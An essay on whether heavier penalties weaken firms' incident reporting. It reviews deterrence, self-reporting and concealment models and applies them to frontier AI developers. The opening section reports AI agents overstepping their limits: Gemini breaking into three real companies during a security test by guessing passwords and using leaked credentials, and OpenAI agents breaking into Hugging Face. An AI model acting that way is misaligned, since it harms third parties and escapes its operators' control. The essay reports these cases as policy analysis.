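# Do Harsher Penalties Weaken Compliance with Monitoring and Reporting Duties? The Evidence and Its Bearing on AI Developers

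## What it means for compliance to erode under punishment

Regulators learn much of what they know about companies from the companies themselves. A chemical works reports its spills, an airline its near-collisions and a bank its suspicious payments, and the law punishes those that don't. A *monitoring obligation* is a legal duty to produce information about oneself for an authority by reporting, keeping records, admitting auditors or disclosing resources. Economists and criminologists have long disagreed about how well heavier punishment gets firms to meet such obligations. Some think compliance can erode under punishment, meaning that firms that would have reported under a mild regime stay silent under a harsh one or arrange to escape it.

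Monitoring obligations now apply to companies that build advanced AI. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models using more than a legally set amount of *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, 2024). California's frontier AI law, SB 53, relies on these companies' reports because they hold much of the relevant expertise. Under this arrangement, described by Ziosi and colleagues in *Trust but Verify* (2026), the companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies get the power to check their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

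A recent case shows the decision that such laws are meant to govern. In May 2026 Google's model Gemini broke into the systems of three real companies during a hacking exercise run by an outside testing firm, Irregular. The model was supposed to retrieve information from a fictional company. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the fictional company had the same name as a real one and that the test environment had an unintended internet connection. In one break-in the model guessed passwords until one worked, and in the other two it used login credentials it had found in a public repository. In late July Irregular told the developers whose models it had been testing. The public heard on 18 September, when Google confirmed a newspaper story. Google said that the model had stopped in all three instances and that the company had notified authorities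 and made sure the three companies knew, according to *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* (The Business Times). Google had seen no need for a public announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (ETV Bharat, 2026).

When a developer receives such a notice, the incident is over and few outsiders know of it. If the developer reports it to the authorities, it may face an investigation, a lawsuit from the company whose passwords the model guessed, and a week of bad press. If it stays silent, it avoids all of these unless somebody talks. It may even be unclear whether the developer has to report. When OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face, California said that the event fell short of SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) noted in *California’s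 first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

### A duty to supply evidence against oneself

A driver who obeys the speed limit has nothing to fear from the camera, but a firm complies with a monitoring obligation by handing over evidence that an authority or a plaintiff can use against it. The worse the incident, the more the firm risks by complying. According to Kolt and colleagues, an AI developer that reports risks revealing trade secrets, damaging its reputation, incurring legal liability, and losing ground to competitors that keep quiet. They add that a duty to disclose the results of safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously, since a developer need not disclose results it never produced.

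Failure to report is also harder to detect than an offence like speeding, which a camera can record, because an unreported accident looks the same to the authority as no accident. The number of reports is therefore a convenient but ambiguous statistic. If reports fall after a tougher law, firms may be having fewer accidents or reporting fewer of them. If reports rise, firms may be having more accidents or disclosing more of them. Measuring the law's effect requires an independent measure of how many accidents there were to report.

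### Two things that "raising sanctions" can mean

The *penalty for silence* is the punishment for failing to report, or for reporting falsely. The *cost of disclosure* is what a truthful report brings on the reporter: fines for the underlying event, lawsuits, investigations and lost reputation. Raising the penalty for silence makes reporting more attractive, while raising the fine for the underlying event makes it less attractive. Politicians who promise tougher sanctions rarely say which they mean, and a single bill can raise both.

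How much the penalty for silence weighs depends on the *detection probability*, the chance that an authority learns of an unreported matter by other means: a whistleblower, a victim, a journalist. The *expected penalty* is that probability times the size of the penalty. With a one-in-ten chance of discovery and a fine of $1 million, it comes to 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000. A firm that expects a truthful report to cost it $300,000 would then save money by saying nothing. Raise the fine to $5 million and the expected penalty is $500,000, which tips the balance towards reporting. But if the legislature at the same time raises the punishment for the break-in, so that a truthful report costs $3 million, silence is the cheaper course again, under a law that is harsher in every respect. (A full account must also count that a firm caught in silence pays for the incident as well; the formal models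 do this, and in this example it changes none of the three answers.)

The claim that harsher penalties weaken compliance can mean two things. One is that people disclose less when disclosure itself brings a harsher penalty, which is close to common sense. The other is that people disclose less when the penalty for silence is harsher. This is surprising, because if people simply weigh one penalty against the other, a larger fine for silence can only encourage disclosure. Anyone who makes the second claim must identify something else that affects the decision.

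### How compliance fails

*Evasion* is breaking the duty and hiding the breach. For example, a café manager who must log the refrigerator's temperature every morning forgets for a fortnight, then writes four degrees in every box. *Avoidance* is lawful. If a reporting duty begins at fifty employees, an employer can stop hiring at forty-nine, and the authority will receive no reports from it. *Stalled output* is work that slows, stops or loses quality because the people who do it fear punishment, as when a clerk who faces dismissal for any mistake checks each form three times and clears half as many. These can overlap. A developer that tests less so as to have less to disclose is practising avoidance, because it has broken no rule, but this is also stalled output, because its safety work is worse.

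Punishment can erode compliance in several ways. Firms may file fewer reports, or false ones, as with the refrigerator log. Their reports may also become less useful, because a firm that fears punishment for leaving something out may report every trivial fault, making the important report hard to find. The number of firms covered by the duty may also fall. A study that counts only reports can miss some of these effects. For example, a heavy penalty for failing to report could double the number of reports while making the average report worse, and such a study would count that as a success.

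### Becker's case for deterrence

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard argument for expecting punishment to work in an essay of 1968, reprinted as Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*. People commit an offence, on this account, if the utility they expect from it exceeds what they could get by spending their time and resources on something else. Offenders differ from others in their costs and benefits, and need not differ in their basic motives. The number of offences *O* is then a function

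O = O(p, f, u)

where *p* is the probability of conviction, *f* the punishment on conviction, and *u* everything else that bears on the choice, such as the income available from lawful work. An increase in *p* or in *f* lowers the expected utility of offending and so tends to reduce offences. Becker meant this to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as burglary, and an unreported incident fits the scheme easily enough, with the penalty for silence as *f* and the detection probability standing in for *p*.

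The model also implies that a government short of inspectors can compensate with larger fines if offenders are neutral towards risk, because only the product *pf* then matters to them. Halving the chance of conviction and doubling the fine would leave the number of offences unchanged while saving the state money on police and courts. At the limit, the best policy would be a tiny probability of conviction and an enormous penalty. Becker saw obstacles to going that far. Offenders who enjoy risk respond more to a change in probability than to an equal percentage change in punishment, and he cited two studies of seven felonies in American states which usually found that pattern. Judges and juries may also refuse to convict when the sentence looks excessive. Still, within the model a larger punishment never produces more offences as long as *p* and *u* are unchanged.

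Much depends on that last condition. Becker's *u* includes a person's willingness to commit an illegal act, and he allowed that education, for instance, might make people more law-abiding. He did not allow for the punishment itself to change that willingness. His reason, according to the encyclopedia entry at FindLaw, was that an analyst who may assume a change of preferences whenever a prediction fails can explain anything. This is a fair point about method, but it does not settle whether punishment actually changes preferences.

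### Responsive regulation

In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) argue that business people act sometimes for money and sometimes from a sense of responsibility, and that a regulator who treats the responsible ones as crooks insults them and loses their good will. Economists now use the term *crowding out* for the general phenomenon, in which people lose their willingness to comply for its own sake once punishment enforces compliance. Ayres and Braithwaite also object to punishment as a first resort because inspectors spend time in court that they could spend inspecting mines. They argue that it also leads firms to exploit loopholes and the state to write more specific rules to close them, until both lose sight of the larger hazards.

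Their evidence comes mainly from Braithwaite's interviews with executives and observation of inspections in the drug, coal-mining and nursing-home industries. Managers have an incentive to describe themselves as conscientious, and the book concedes that some economists will call such talk humbug. Its evidence about what firms did is better. Profit-making nursing homes often agreed to costly improvements when an inspector asked, even in places where the authorities never prosecuted, which is hard to explain by expected penalties. But this shows only that some firms comply without punishment, not that punishment would have made them stop.

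Responsive regulation keeps severe penalties in reserve, so it isn't a case for leniency either. Under its *enforcement pyramid*, the regulator begins with persuasion, moves to harsher measures only when a firm fails to respond, and eases off again when the firm reforms. The final penalty is meant to be severe, on the reasoning that an agency with a fearsome last resort will seldom have to use it. The case for the pyramid includes a wartime American price controller's estimate that 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule unconditionally, 5 per cent would try to evade it, and the other 75 per cent would obey if the threat to the dishonest 5 per cent was credible. This was an official's impression, not a measurement, but it illustrates the idea that punishing a few firms keeps most of the others cooperating. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* calls the scheme arguably the most influential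 model of regulatory enforcement of recent years.

The name "tit-for-tat" comes from game theory. Scholz's *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* models regulator and firm as players who meet repeatedly. It finds that cooperation depends on a regulator that is both vengeful and forgiving, suitable sanctions, and firms that care enough about future encounters to pass up a quick gain from evasion. These firms could be as selfish as Becker's, so the case for trying cooperation first does not depend entirely on good will.

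Responsive regulation is difficult to apply to monitoring obligations because a regulator can respond to a defection only if it notices one. Nursing-home inspectors can see bedsores for themselves, but an authority that waits for incident reports cannot tell from an empty inbox whether a firm is cooperating. Becker's scheme has the same problem, but it has a crude remedy, which is to make the penalty large enough to offset a small chance of discovery. Responsive regulation needs another way to detect defections before its pyramid can work.

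### Possible shapes of the relation

In Becker's account, compliance either rises steadily as the penalty for not reporting increases, or rises and then levels off. It levels off when almost every firm that knows of an incident already prefers reporting it to risking the penalty. Raising the penalty further then changes few decisions, and firms that have not detected an incident cannot report it, however high the penalty.

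*Minimally Sufficient Deterrence* (Braithwaite 2018) draws a different curve, in which compliance falls at first and then rises as punishment becomes more severe. In this account, coercion makes some people give in and others defiant, and compliance is the net result. Defiance usually outweighs deterrence at low levels of punishment, and deterrence outweighs defiance only when punishment is so severe that enough people give up resisting. Braithwaite based the curve loosely on psychological experiments about how people react to threats. Nobody has fitted it to data on firms, and it is an open question whether a corporation with a legal department responds with defiance as an experimental subject does.

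Compliance can also rise with penalties up to a point and then fall. A moderate fine prompts firms to report, while a ruinous one makes it worth paying for better concealment or for restructuring the business so that the law no longer applies. Juries' reluctance to convict when penalties are severe, which Becker noted, also weakens deterrence. If doubling the penalty cuts the chance of conviction by more than half, the expected penalty falls.

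These shapes have conflicting implications for legislators. On Braithwaite's curve a modest fine is the worst choice, while on a curve that rises and then falls it may be the best. A study that compares only two penalty levels cannot distinguish the curves, because compliance could drop between those levels on either one, depending on where the levels lie. Penalty severity can also mean either the maximum fine the law allows or the punishment firms actually receive, and Ayres and Braithwaite want a high maximum that is rarely used. If they are right, compliance could rise with the statutory maximum and fall with greater willingness to impose it.

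## Models of reporting, concealment and the size of the penalty

Any curve relating penalties to compliance aggregates the decisions of firms that have learned of an incident and must choose whether to report it. Economists have modelled such decisions since at least the 1980s. Harford (1987), in *Self-Reporting of Pollution and the Firm’s Behavior under Imperfectly Enforceable Regulations*, drew on American law to model a profit-maximising firm subject to a pollution standard and a reporting requirement, neither of which the authority could fully enforce. Later models make it possible to identify the conditions under which a harsher penalty would lead to fewer reports.

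### The basic decision

Take a firm that knows it has had an incident. If it reports, it bears the cost of disclosure, R. If it says nothing, the authority may find out anyway, with detection probability p, and then the firm bears R and the penalty for silence, N, on top. Silence therefore costs p(R + N) on average. A firm that cares only about average cost reports if

R ≤ p(R + N), which is the same as R ≤ Np/(1 − p).

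This means the penalty must be at least R(1 − p)/p. If the authority would discover half of all unreported incidents, the penalty must be at least equal to the cost of disclosure. If it would discover one in ten, the penalty must be at least nine times that cost, and if it would discover one in a hundred, at least ninety-nine times.

The standard treatment is Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). They write r for the sanction on people who report themselves and s for the sanction on people whom inspectors catch, so people report if r ≤ ps. This is the condition above, with r = R and s = R + N. Arun Malik independently developed a model of self-reported pollution, which he published in 1993.

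Kaplow and Shavell's main result is that the authority should set r equal to, or slightly below, the sanction an offender would expect to pay by staying silent. Suppose inspectors examine one firm in five and the sanction on discovery is $10m, so that an offender expects to pay $2m. If the authority offers a sanction of $2m, or slightly less, to anyone who confesses, offenders will accept. Firms have no more reason to offend than before, because they still expect to pay $2m if they do, but inspectors no longer need to examine the firms that have confessed. Firms that dislike risk also gain, because they pay a known sum instead of facing a gamble. As in Becker's model, the best sanction for those who stay silent is the largest one they can pay, so the theory of self-reporting initially supports heavy penalties for silence.

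Kaplow and Shavell extend the model to offences that differ in gravity, which matters for incident reports because a firm can confess to something small to hide something large. They find that the authority should inspect firms that report nothing most often, those that report minor offences less often, and those that admit the gravest offences not at all. If r̄ is the highest sanction for a confessed offence and s̄ is the most a firm can pay, a firm whose report brings a sanction of rᵢ should face inspection with probability (r̄ − rᵢ)/(s̄ − rᵢ). With r̄ = $20m and s̄ = $100m, that is 20 per cent for a firm that reports nothing and about 11 per cent for one that admits to an offence carrying a $10m sanction.

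Even in this favorable setting, inspectors' mistakes create a problem. If the scheme works as designed, every guilty firm reports, so the only firms inspectors punish for silence are innocent ones they have misjudged. Kaplow and Shavell accept that this may be a reason to lower the sanction when firms dislike risk.

The authority in their model sets r, but a real regulator cannot waive the lawsuits, lost customers and bad press that make up much of R. Even if it cuts the fine for a reported incident to zero, R may still be too high for firms to report. Detection probabilities also differ between firms. With R and N both at $20m, a firm reports if its own chance of discovery is at least one half, so the authority receives reports of incidents with visible victims but not of those that stay within the firm. Innes (2000), in *Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement When Violators Have Heterogeneous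 Probabilities of Apprehension*, concludes that the best scheme in this setting induces reports only from violators at high risk of being caught and leaves the rest to ordinary enforcement.

### Paying to stay hidden

A firm can also make detection less likely by deleting logs, settling with a victim in exchange for a confidentiality clause, or limiting the investigation to a few people and a lawyer. Innes (2001), in *Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement*, studies spending on such efforts, which he calls "avoidance" although hiding an offence is evasion. He argues that this spending is another reason to induce reports, because a firm that has reported has no reason to spend money on hiding. *Avoidance Costs in Optimal Penalties* adds that such costs are hard to observe directly but may be very large in total.

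How far concealment shifts the reporting decision depends on how well it works. For illustration, let the firm spend an amount c on it, and let every extra dollar cut the detection probability by the same proportion:

p = p₀e^(−kc)

Here p₀ is the detection probability without any concealment and k measures how much secrecy money buys. Silence now costs c + p₀e^(−kc)(R + N). The firm keeps spending until one more dollar of concealment saves only one dollar of expected penalty. If kp₀(R + N) is greater than 1, it stops at c = (1/k) ln(kp₀(R + N)). Detection has by then fallen to 1/(k(R + N)), and the cheapest possible silence costs

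(1/k)(1 + ln(kp₀(R + N))).

If kp₀(R + N) is 1 or less, even the first dollar is wasted and the basic condition stands. Otherwise the firm reports once this cost reaches R, which requires a penalty of

N = e^(kR − 1)/(kp₀) − R.

For example, let p₀ be 0.5, so that half of all incidents would come out if nobody hid them. Let k be 0.1 per $1m, so that each million spent on concealment cuts the probability of detection by about a tenth, and let R be $20m. A penalty of $20m would be enough if firms could not conceal incidents, but concealment raises the required penalty to about $34.4m.

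| Penalty for silence, N | Spending on concealment | Detection probability | Total cost of silence | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1m | $0.5m | 0.48 | $10.5m | hides |
| $10m | $4.1m | 0.33 | $14.1m | hides |
| $20m | $6.9m | 0.25 | $16.9m | hides |
| $30m | $9.2m | 0.20 | $19.2m | hides |
| $35m | none | – | more than $20m | reports |

Below the threshold, raising the penalty only increases concealment. The authority learns of 48 incidents in a hundred when the penalty is $1m, 20 in a hundred when it is $30m, and all of them when it is $35m. Compliance falls before it rises, roughly as in Braithwaite's curve, but here the firms are acting on calculation rather than defiance. A government that raised the penalty from $1m to $30m would see known incidents drop by more than half and could easily conclude that the industry had become safer.

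The threshold is also very sensitive to R. Doubling the cost of disclosure to $40m raises the penalty needed to induce a report from $34.4m to about $362m, because R sits in the exponent and every further $10m of R multiplies the required R + N by about 2.7. A single penalty of $35m would therefore get incidents that cost $20m to disclose reported, but it would lead firms to conceal the $40m ones more thoroughly, so that 13 per cent would be detected, compared with 24 per cent under a penalty of $1m. These are presumably the incidents that the authority most wants to hear about. Current AI laws cap their penalties, so a legislature can't simply raise the penalty to match the threshold, but halving the cost of disclosing these incidents would do as much as multiplying the penalty by ten.

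The numbers are not drawn from any industry, and the formula rests on generous assumptions. It assumes that the firm knows p₀ and k, is indifferent to risk, can pay whatever it owes, and bears the same R whether it confesses or an inspector catches it. It also assumes that concealment carries no extra penalty, and that spending more on concealment always makes it more effective but never perfect. The last assumption matters because if $15m bought perfect secrecy, a firm with an R of $20m would never report, however large the penalty.

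Even so, concealment does not change the direction of the effect. A higher N can make silent firms hide better, but it doesn't change the cost of reporting, so it can't make a firm that would have reported stay silent. A higher penalty could do that only if it also affected something the model holds fixed: the chance of punishment, the cost of reporting honestly, what the firm knows, or whether the law covers the firm.

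### Courts that hesitate over large fines

*Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* observes that economists in Becker's tradition let the legislature choose the fine and the probability of detection separately, then describes its own case in which deterrence falls as the expected punishment grows. In *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, Andreoni (1991) links the two through the court's decision to convict. If a court convicts only when it has no reasonable doubt, a larger penalty lowers the probability of conviction, and penalties set at the maximum may encourage the offence.

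The reasoning is roughly that a juror can make two mistakes, convicting an innocent firm or acquitting a guilty one. If the fine is mild enough that she thinks them equally bad, she convicts whenever guilt looks more likely than not. If the fine is so large that a wrongful conviction seems nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, she convicts only when she is at least 90 per cent sure. If her estimates of the probability of guilt are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent across cases, she convicts in half of them under the mild fine and in a tenth under the severe one.

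Whether the expected fine also falls depends on how much the fine must rise before wrongful conviction seems nine times as bad to her. If the fine must rise ninefold, the expected fine rises to 1.8 times its old level, because she convicts a fifth as often. If the fine only has to triple, the expected fine falls by 40 per cent.

Reporting can fall when the expected fine falls. Ignoring concealment, the earlier firm, with an R of $20m and a detection probability of one half, has just enough reason to report if discovery always brings a $20m penalty. If the penalty rises to $60m but courts impose it in only 30 per cent of discovered cases, the firm expects to pay $18m on top of R if the authority discovers the incident. The expected cost of silence is then 0.5 × $38m = $19m, which is less than R, so the firm does not report.

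Regulators often fine firms without a jury and on a lower standard of proof, so this effect is probably weaker for reporting duties than for burglary. But it may not disappear, because an official whose only options are a ruinous fine and a warning letter may well choose the warning.

### Firms that prefer not to know

A firm can report only what it knows, and what it knows depends on how hard it looks. Kaplow and Shavell touch on this when they ask why people so often fail to report. They suggest that the reward for confessing may be too small, that people may have good reason to think nobody will catch them, or that they may not know what they have done. Their example of the last is a firm that uses a chemical without realising that the law lists it as toxic. They treat such ignorance as accidental, but a firm can also choose not to look.

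If the law punishes silence only in firms that knew of the incident, a firm that never looked does not pay N, the penalty for silence. It pays R if the incident comes out, which happens with probability p, so on average it pays pR. That is less than it would pay if it reported the incident, or if it knew and stayed silent. Ignorance is therefore the cheapest course unless knowledge has some value of its own, for example because engineers can repair a fault before it does more damage. Compared with reporting, ignorance saves the firm (1 − p)R. This saving does not depend on N, so a higher penalty for silence gives a firm that intends to report whatever it finds no reason to look less hard.

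But firms that report in good faith can incur the penalty too. A report may arrive late or leave something out, or officials may decide with hindsight that it was misleading. Let *a* be the chance that a good-faith report incurs the penalty. Ignorance then saves (1 − p)R + *a*N, which grows without limit as N rises. Take R = $20m and p = 0.5 again, let *a* be 0.05, and let early discovery of the fault be worth $15m to the firm. Under a penalty of $40m, ignorance saves $12m, which is less than the $15m, so the firm tests its product. It reports what it finds, because a report costs $22m on average and silence costs $30m. Under a penalty of $400m, ignorance saves $30m, so the firm stops testing and has no finding to report.

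This is a genuine reversal, and it closely fits the worry of Kolt and colleagues that disclosure duties will deter AI developers from rigorous testing. It occurs only if the law accepts ignorance as an excuse and leaves honest reporters at some risk. A legislature can weaken the excuse by making tests compulsory, although a firm may comply by running tests that are unlikely to find anything. It can reduce the risk by reserving the penalty for deliberate silence. I think this second remedy may be harder to apply than it looks, since inspectors would have to prove intent.

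### Firms that cannot pay, and firms that leave

A firm cannot pay more than it has. Kaplow and Shavell interpret the maximum sanction as the offender's wealth. If that wealth is W, the reporting condition becomes R ≤ pW once R + N exceeds W. A company worth $30m with an R of $20m and a detection probability of one half expects to lose at most $15m by staying silent, so it stays silent whether the statutory fine is $50m or $5bn. Legislators also must write one rule for firms of very different sizes. *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* (1991) finds that the best fine is then generally below the wealth of the richest offenders, and may be below the wealth of most offenders.

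When a firm's assets are limited, raising the penalty eventually stops increasing reporting. It can even reduce reporting once the firm has failed to report an incident. If the penalty for the first hidden incident is already enough to bankrupt the company, the penalty for hiding a second adds no deterrent, while reporting the second may lead investigators to the first. Under a milder penalty, the same company would still have had something to lose by hiding the second incident, and might have reported it.

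Exit depends on how much it costs a firm to be covered by the law. If honest reporters never incur N, a higher N costs them nothing and gives them no reason to leave. If they occasionally incur it by mistake, each increase makes the covered activity slightly less profitable, and the firms with the thinnest margins drop the activity or shrink it below the legal threshold. This avoidance is hard to see in the statistics, because the remaining firms may report every incident, giving a perfect compliance rate, while the authority receives fewer reports than before.

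### Reports that bury other reports

Banks face fines if they fail to tell the authorities about transactions that look like money laundering. Takáts (2011) argues in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* that excessive fines lead banks to report transactions that are less and less suspicious. Government agencies use the reports to decide what to investigate, so the extra reports dilute the information and can reduce how much the agencies learn.

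Suppose filing a report costs a bank $100 in staff time. If the bank doesn't report a transaction that turns out to be laundering, the authority finds out one time in ten and fines it. With a $10,000 fine, the bank reports any transaction with at least a 10 per cent chance of being laundering, because at that point the expected fine is $100. With a $1m fine, the threshold falls to 0.1 per cent. Suppose the bank has 1,000 transactions that each carry a 20 per cent chance of being criminal and 100,000 that each carry a 0.2 per cent chance. Under the smaller fine, the agency receives 1,000 reports, about 200 of which involve laundering. Under the larger fine, it receives 101,000 reports, about 400 of which involve laundering. The larger fine doubles the number of criminal transactions reported, but if the agency only has the staff to investigate 1,000 reports and can't tell the two kinds apart,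 it catches about four launderers instead of 200.

The last condition matters most, because if banks ranked their reports from most to least suspicious, the agency could start at the top and lose nothing.

The evidence from actual reports is only suggestive. American banks filed approximately 840,000 suspicious activity reports in 2014 and over 1.1 million in 2019, according to official figures cited by Gao et al. (2022). Defensive filing could explain this rise of about 30 per cent, but so could more laundering or better monitoring. Takáts, in a 2006 draft, describes the empirical evidence as consistent with his model, which is a weaker claim than that it rules out other explanations. Unger and van Waarden (2009), in *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*, compare countries. The United States and European governments had adopted rules that left more to the banks' own assessment of risk in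 order to get fewer reports. In most countries the number of reports rose and the quality of information fell, which Unger and van Waarden blame on the fear of sanctions. In the Netherlands the number fell and the quality improved, which they attribute to differences in legal institutions and culture. If they are right, the size of the fine is only part of the explanation.

Italian data point the other way. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared changes in reporting at banks after on-site inspections with changes at uninspected banks over the same period. Inspections led to more reports, notably when the authority followed up with some intervention, and the increase was not confined to low-quality reports. This is good evidence that pressure can produce useful information, but it doesn't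 directly test Takáts's model, because the banks faced closer scrutiny rather than larger fines. Specialists still worry about over-reporting, which dalla Pellegrina et al. call a crucial shortcoming that any anti-money-laundering scheme aims to fix.

A bank's suspicious activity report is about a customer, so the bank loses little by filing it, and when R is small almost any fine will produce a report. An AI developer that reports an incident, however, is reporting itself. It has far fewer events to consider, and a large R discourages it from reporting the doubtful ones. Defensive over-reporting seems more likely where a law requires developers to report near misses or minor malfunctions, which are numerous and do them little harm to admit.

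### A model of an AI vendor and its customer

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, ask why AI companies produce so much documentation while harms persist. Their model has a vendor that sells an AI system and a deployer that uses it. The vendor chooses how open the system is to audit, *t*, and how much effort to put into reducing harm, *e*. The deployer buys only if *t* reaches a required minimum *t̄*, and then decides how closely to monitor the system, *m*. Harm occurs with probability θ − *e*, where θ is the risk when the vendor does nothing about it. The penalty depends on evidence, which becomes more likely with both openness and monitoring:

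p(t, m) = 1 − exp(−αt − βm)

The constants α and β measure how much evidence each produces. Independent auditors can add exposure, Δ, that the vendor cannot control.

In equilibrium the vendor stops exactly at the minimum, so *t** = *t̄*. Once it has made the sale, more openness would cost money and generate evidence against it while earning nothing. Effort against harm is another matter, because it lowers the chance that there will be anything to punish. As long as some harm remains, the vendor chooses

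e* = (λF/kₑ)[H(t̄, m*) + Δ], with H(t̄, m*) = 1 − exp(−αt̄ − βm*)/(1 + βm*).

Here λF is the scale of the penalty and kₑ the cost of reducing harm. H is the vendor's exposure through ordinary evidence, adjusted because deployers monitor less when the system is safer. A larger penalty raises *e**. Burnat and Davidson call the outcome *proxy compliance* when the vendor meets the minimum for openness but does less to reduce harm than would be best for society.

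The three worked settings use θ = 0.6 and *t̄* = 0.2, with the other constants, including λF, set to 1. The socially best level of effort is 0.6. The switching cost, which is what a deployer would lose by moving to another vendor, matters because a deployer that can't credibly threaten to leave has less use for evidence and so collects less.

| Setting | Switching cost | Independent audit, Δ | Monitoring, m* | Effort against harm, e* | Expected harm |
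|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in, no audit | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Portability only | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Combined reform | 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

The penalty is the same in all three rows. Doubling it in the setting with high lock-in and re-solving the equations gives an effort of about 0.41 and an expected harm of about 0.19. This is a better result than portability gives, but openness stays at 0.2. The penalty in this model applies to harm that comes to light, so it adds to the cost of disclosure and does not punish silence. A heavier penalty therefore makes the product safer but produces no more information. To get more information, the authority has to raise the minimum or send in its own auditors. Independent audits also make up for weak penalties. A sufficient condition for the best level of effort, e^FB, is Δ ≥ kₑe^FB/(λF), so doubling the penalty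 halves the amount of auditing that is sure to be enough. Burnat and Davidson warn that ceremonial audits, or audits by captured firms, would add very little to Δ.

All of this applies to vendors that stay in the market. A vendor takes part only if the benefit of a sale, B, satisfies

B > ½kₜt̄² + ½kₑe*² + λF(θ − e*)[p(t̄, m*) + Δ],

where kₜ is the cost of openness. With high lock-in the right-hand side comes to about 0.12, and doubling the penalty takes it to about 0.18. A vendor for whom a sale is worth 0.15 would sell under the original penalty and withdraw under the doubled one, which is the problem of exit again.

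Burnat and Davidson also add a duty to report incidents, which puts a term μρ next to λF[H + Δ] in the equation for *e**. Here ρ is the chance that an incident reaches the regulator in usable form, and μ is the scale of the sanction that follows. Raising either one increases effort to prevent harm. But they take ρ as given, and the concealment example suggests that it would fall as μ rises, since disclosure exposes the vendor to the sanction. If doubling μ cut ρ by more than half, the heavier sanction would reduce effort. Their model can't settle this because it has a single vendor and a single period, and everyone in it knows how risky the system is, so nobody has private information to report. Burnat and Davidson present their numbers as illustrative.

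### Races between developers

A family of models by The Anh Han and co-authors adds competition. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), developers race through *W* steps towards a large prize, *B*. A safe developer pays a cost at each step and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one pays nothing and moves at a speed *s* greater than 1, but with probability *p_r* it suffers a disaster and loses everything it has gained. Developers tend to copy rivals that are doing better.

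When the prize is close and dwarfs the income along the way, two inequalities describe the outcome. Two safe developers share the prize. Two unsafe ones share it too and get there *s* times as fast, but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − *p_r*. Safety is therefore better for developers as a group if 1 > *s*(1 − *p_r*), or

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

An individual developer also has to think about meeting a rival of the other type. Against a safe rival an unsafe developer takes the whole prize, which is two shares, and the safe one gets nothing. Counting both types of rival equally, safety earns one share and recklessness 3*s*(1 − *p_r*). Safe conduct therefore spreads by imitation only if

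p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

If an unsafe developer is 50% faster than a safe one, *s* = 1.5 and the boundaries are 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, developers act safely without regulation. Between the two values, they all cut corners, although they would all be better off acting safely. Below 0.33, they also cut corners, but this is the better outcome by the model's measure of welfare. Regulation therefore helps only in the middle range. The 2019 paper also covers long races, where income along the way matters more than the prize. Safe strategies do much better in these races, and under some conditions welfare would rise if developers took more risks.

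Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, introduce a sanction that reduces an unsafe developer's speed. The slowdown is the punishment itself, not stalled output. With *s* = 1.5, a sanction of 1 leaves the unsafe developer at speed 0.5, half as fast as a safe one, so cutting corners no longer wins races. This helps in the middle range of *p_r*, but it also suppresses risk-taking in much of the range where *p_r* is below 0.33, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. A sanction of 0.5 causes less over-regulation but does less good in the middle range. A regulator that knew *p_r* could apply the sanction only to the races that need it, but nobody knows *p_r* for a new technology.

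Their solution is to punish only broken promises. Before a race, developers may commit to safety, and the commitment takes effect if both agree. Those who commit and then cut corners are punished, while those who decline may take any risks they like. The safe developers cut corners themselves if the rival won't commit, so the rival can't win easily by refusing. In simulations with a hundred developers, open risk-taking wins when the risk is low and safe strategies win when it is higher, without anyone having to estimate *p_r*. Where punishment is weak or harms the developer that inflicts it, some developers who break their commitments survive.

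The conclusion about over-regulation depends heavily on whose welfare is counted, and the models count only the developers' average payoff. The 2019 paper considers disasters that spread to other participants in the race and finds the same boundaries, but it also leaves out people outside the race. If outsiders are included, and each developer's disaster does them harm equal to *d* times a safe developer's share of the prize, safety is better for everyone taken together when *p_r* > (*s* − 1)/(*s* + *d*). With *s* = 1.5 and *d* = 3.5, the lower boundary drops from 0.33 to 0.10. The upper boundary stays at 0.78 because developers still ignore the harm to outsiders. Most of the risk-taking that counts as beneficial in the original models then becomes conduct that regulation should restrain.

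Neither the 2019 model nor the 2021 paper includes reporting. In the 2021 paper, an institution that punishes corner-cutting can see who is doing it. In the 2019 model, an unsafe developer has some chance of being found out at each step and losing that step's income, but no developer can spend money to reduce that chance. If they could, those with the most to lose from the sanction would spend the most on secrecy, as the silent firms do in the concealment example.

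## Coercing skilled people: labour models and the record of weapons scientists

The models discussed so far treat a firm as a single decision-maker that knows what happened and picks the cheaper course. In practice, a report usually begins with an engineer who notices something odd in a log, investigates it, and writes it up for a manager who could not have found it herself. These employees feel a penalty on the firm as pressure from their superiors, and how they respond affects what the firm reports to the authority.

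Economists have studied how punishment affects workers mostly through slavery and forced labour, and a few governments have tried threatening scientists. Both situations differ greatly, morally and practically, from work in a compliance department. But the punishment in these cases was severe enough to visibly affect the work, and stalled output is hard to observe under milder regimes.

### Effort and care

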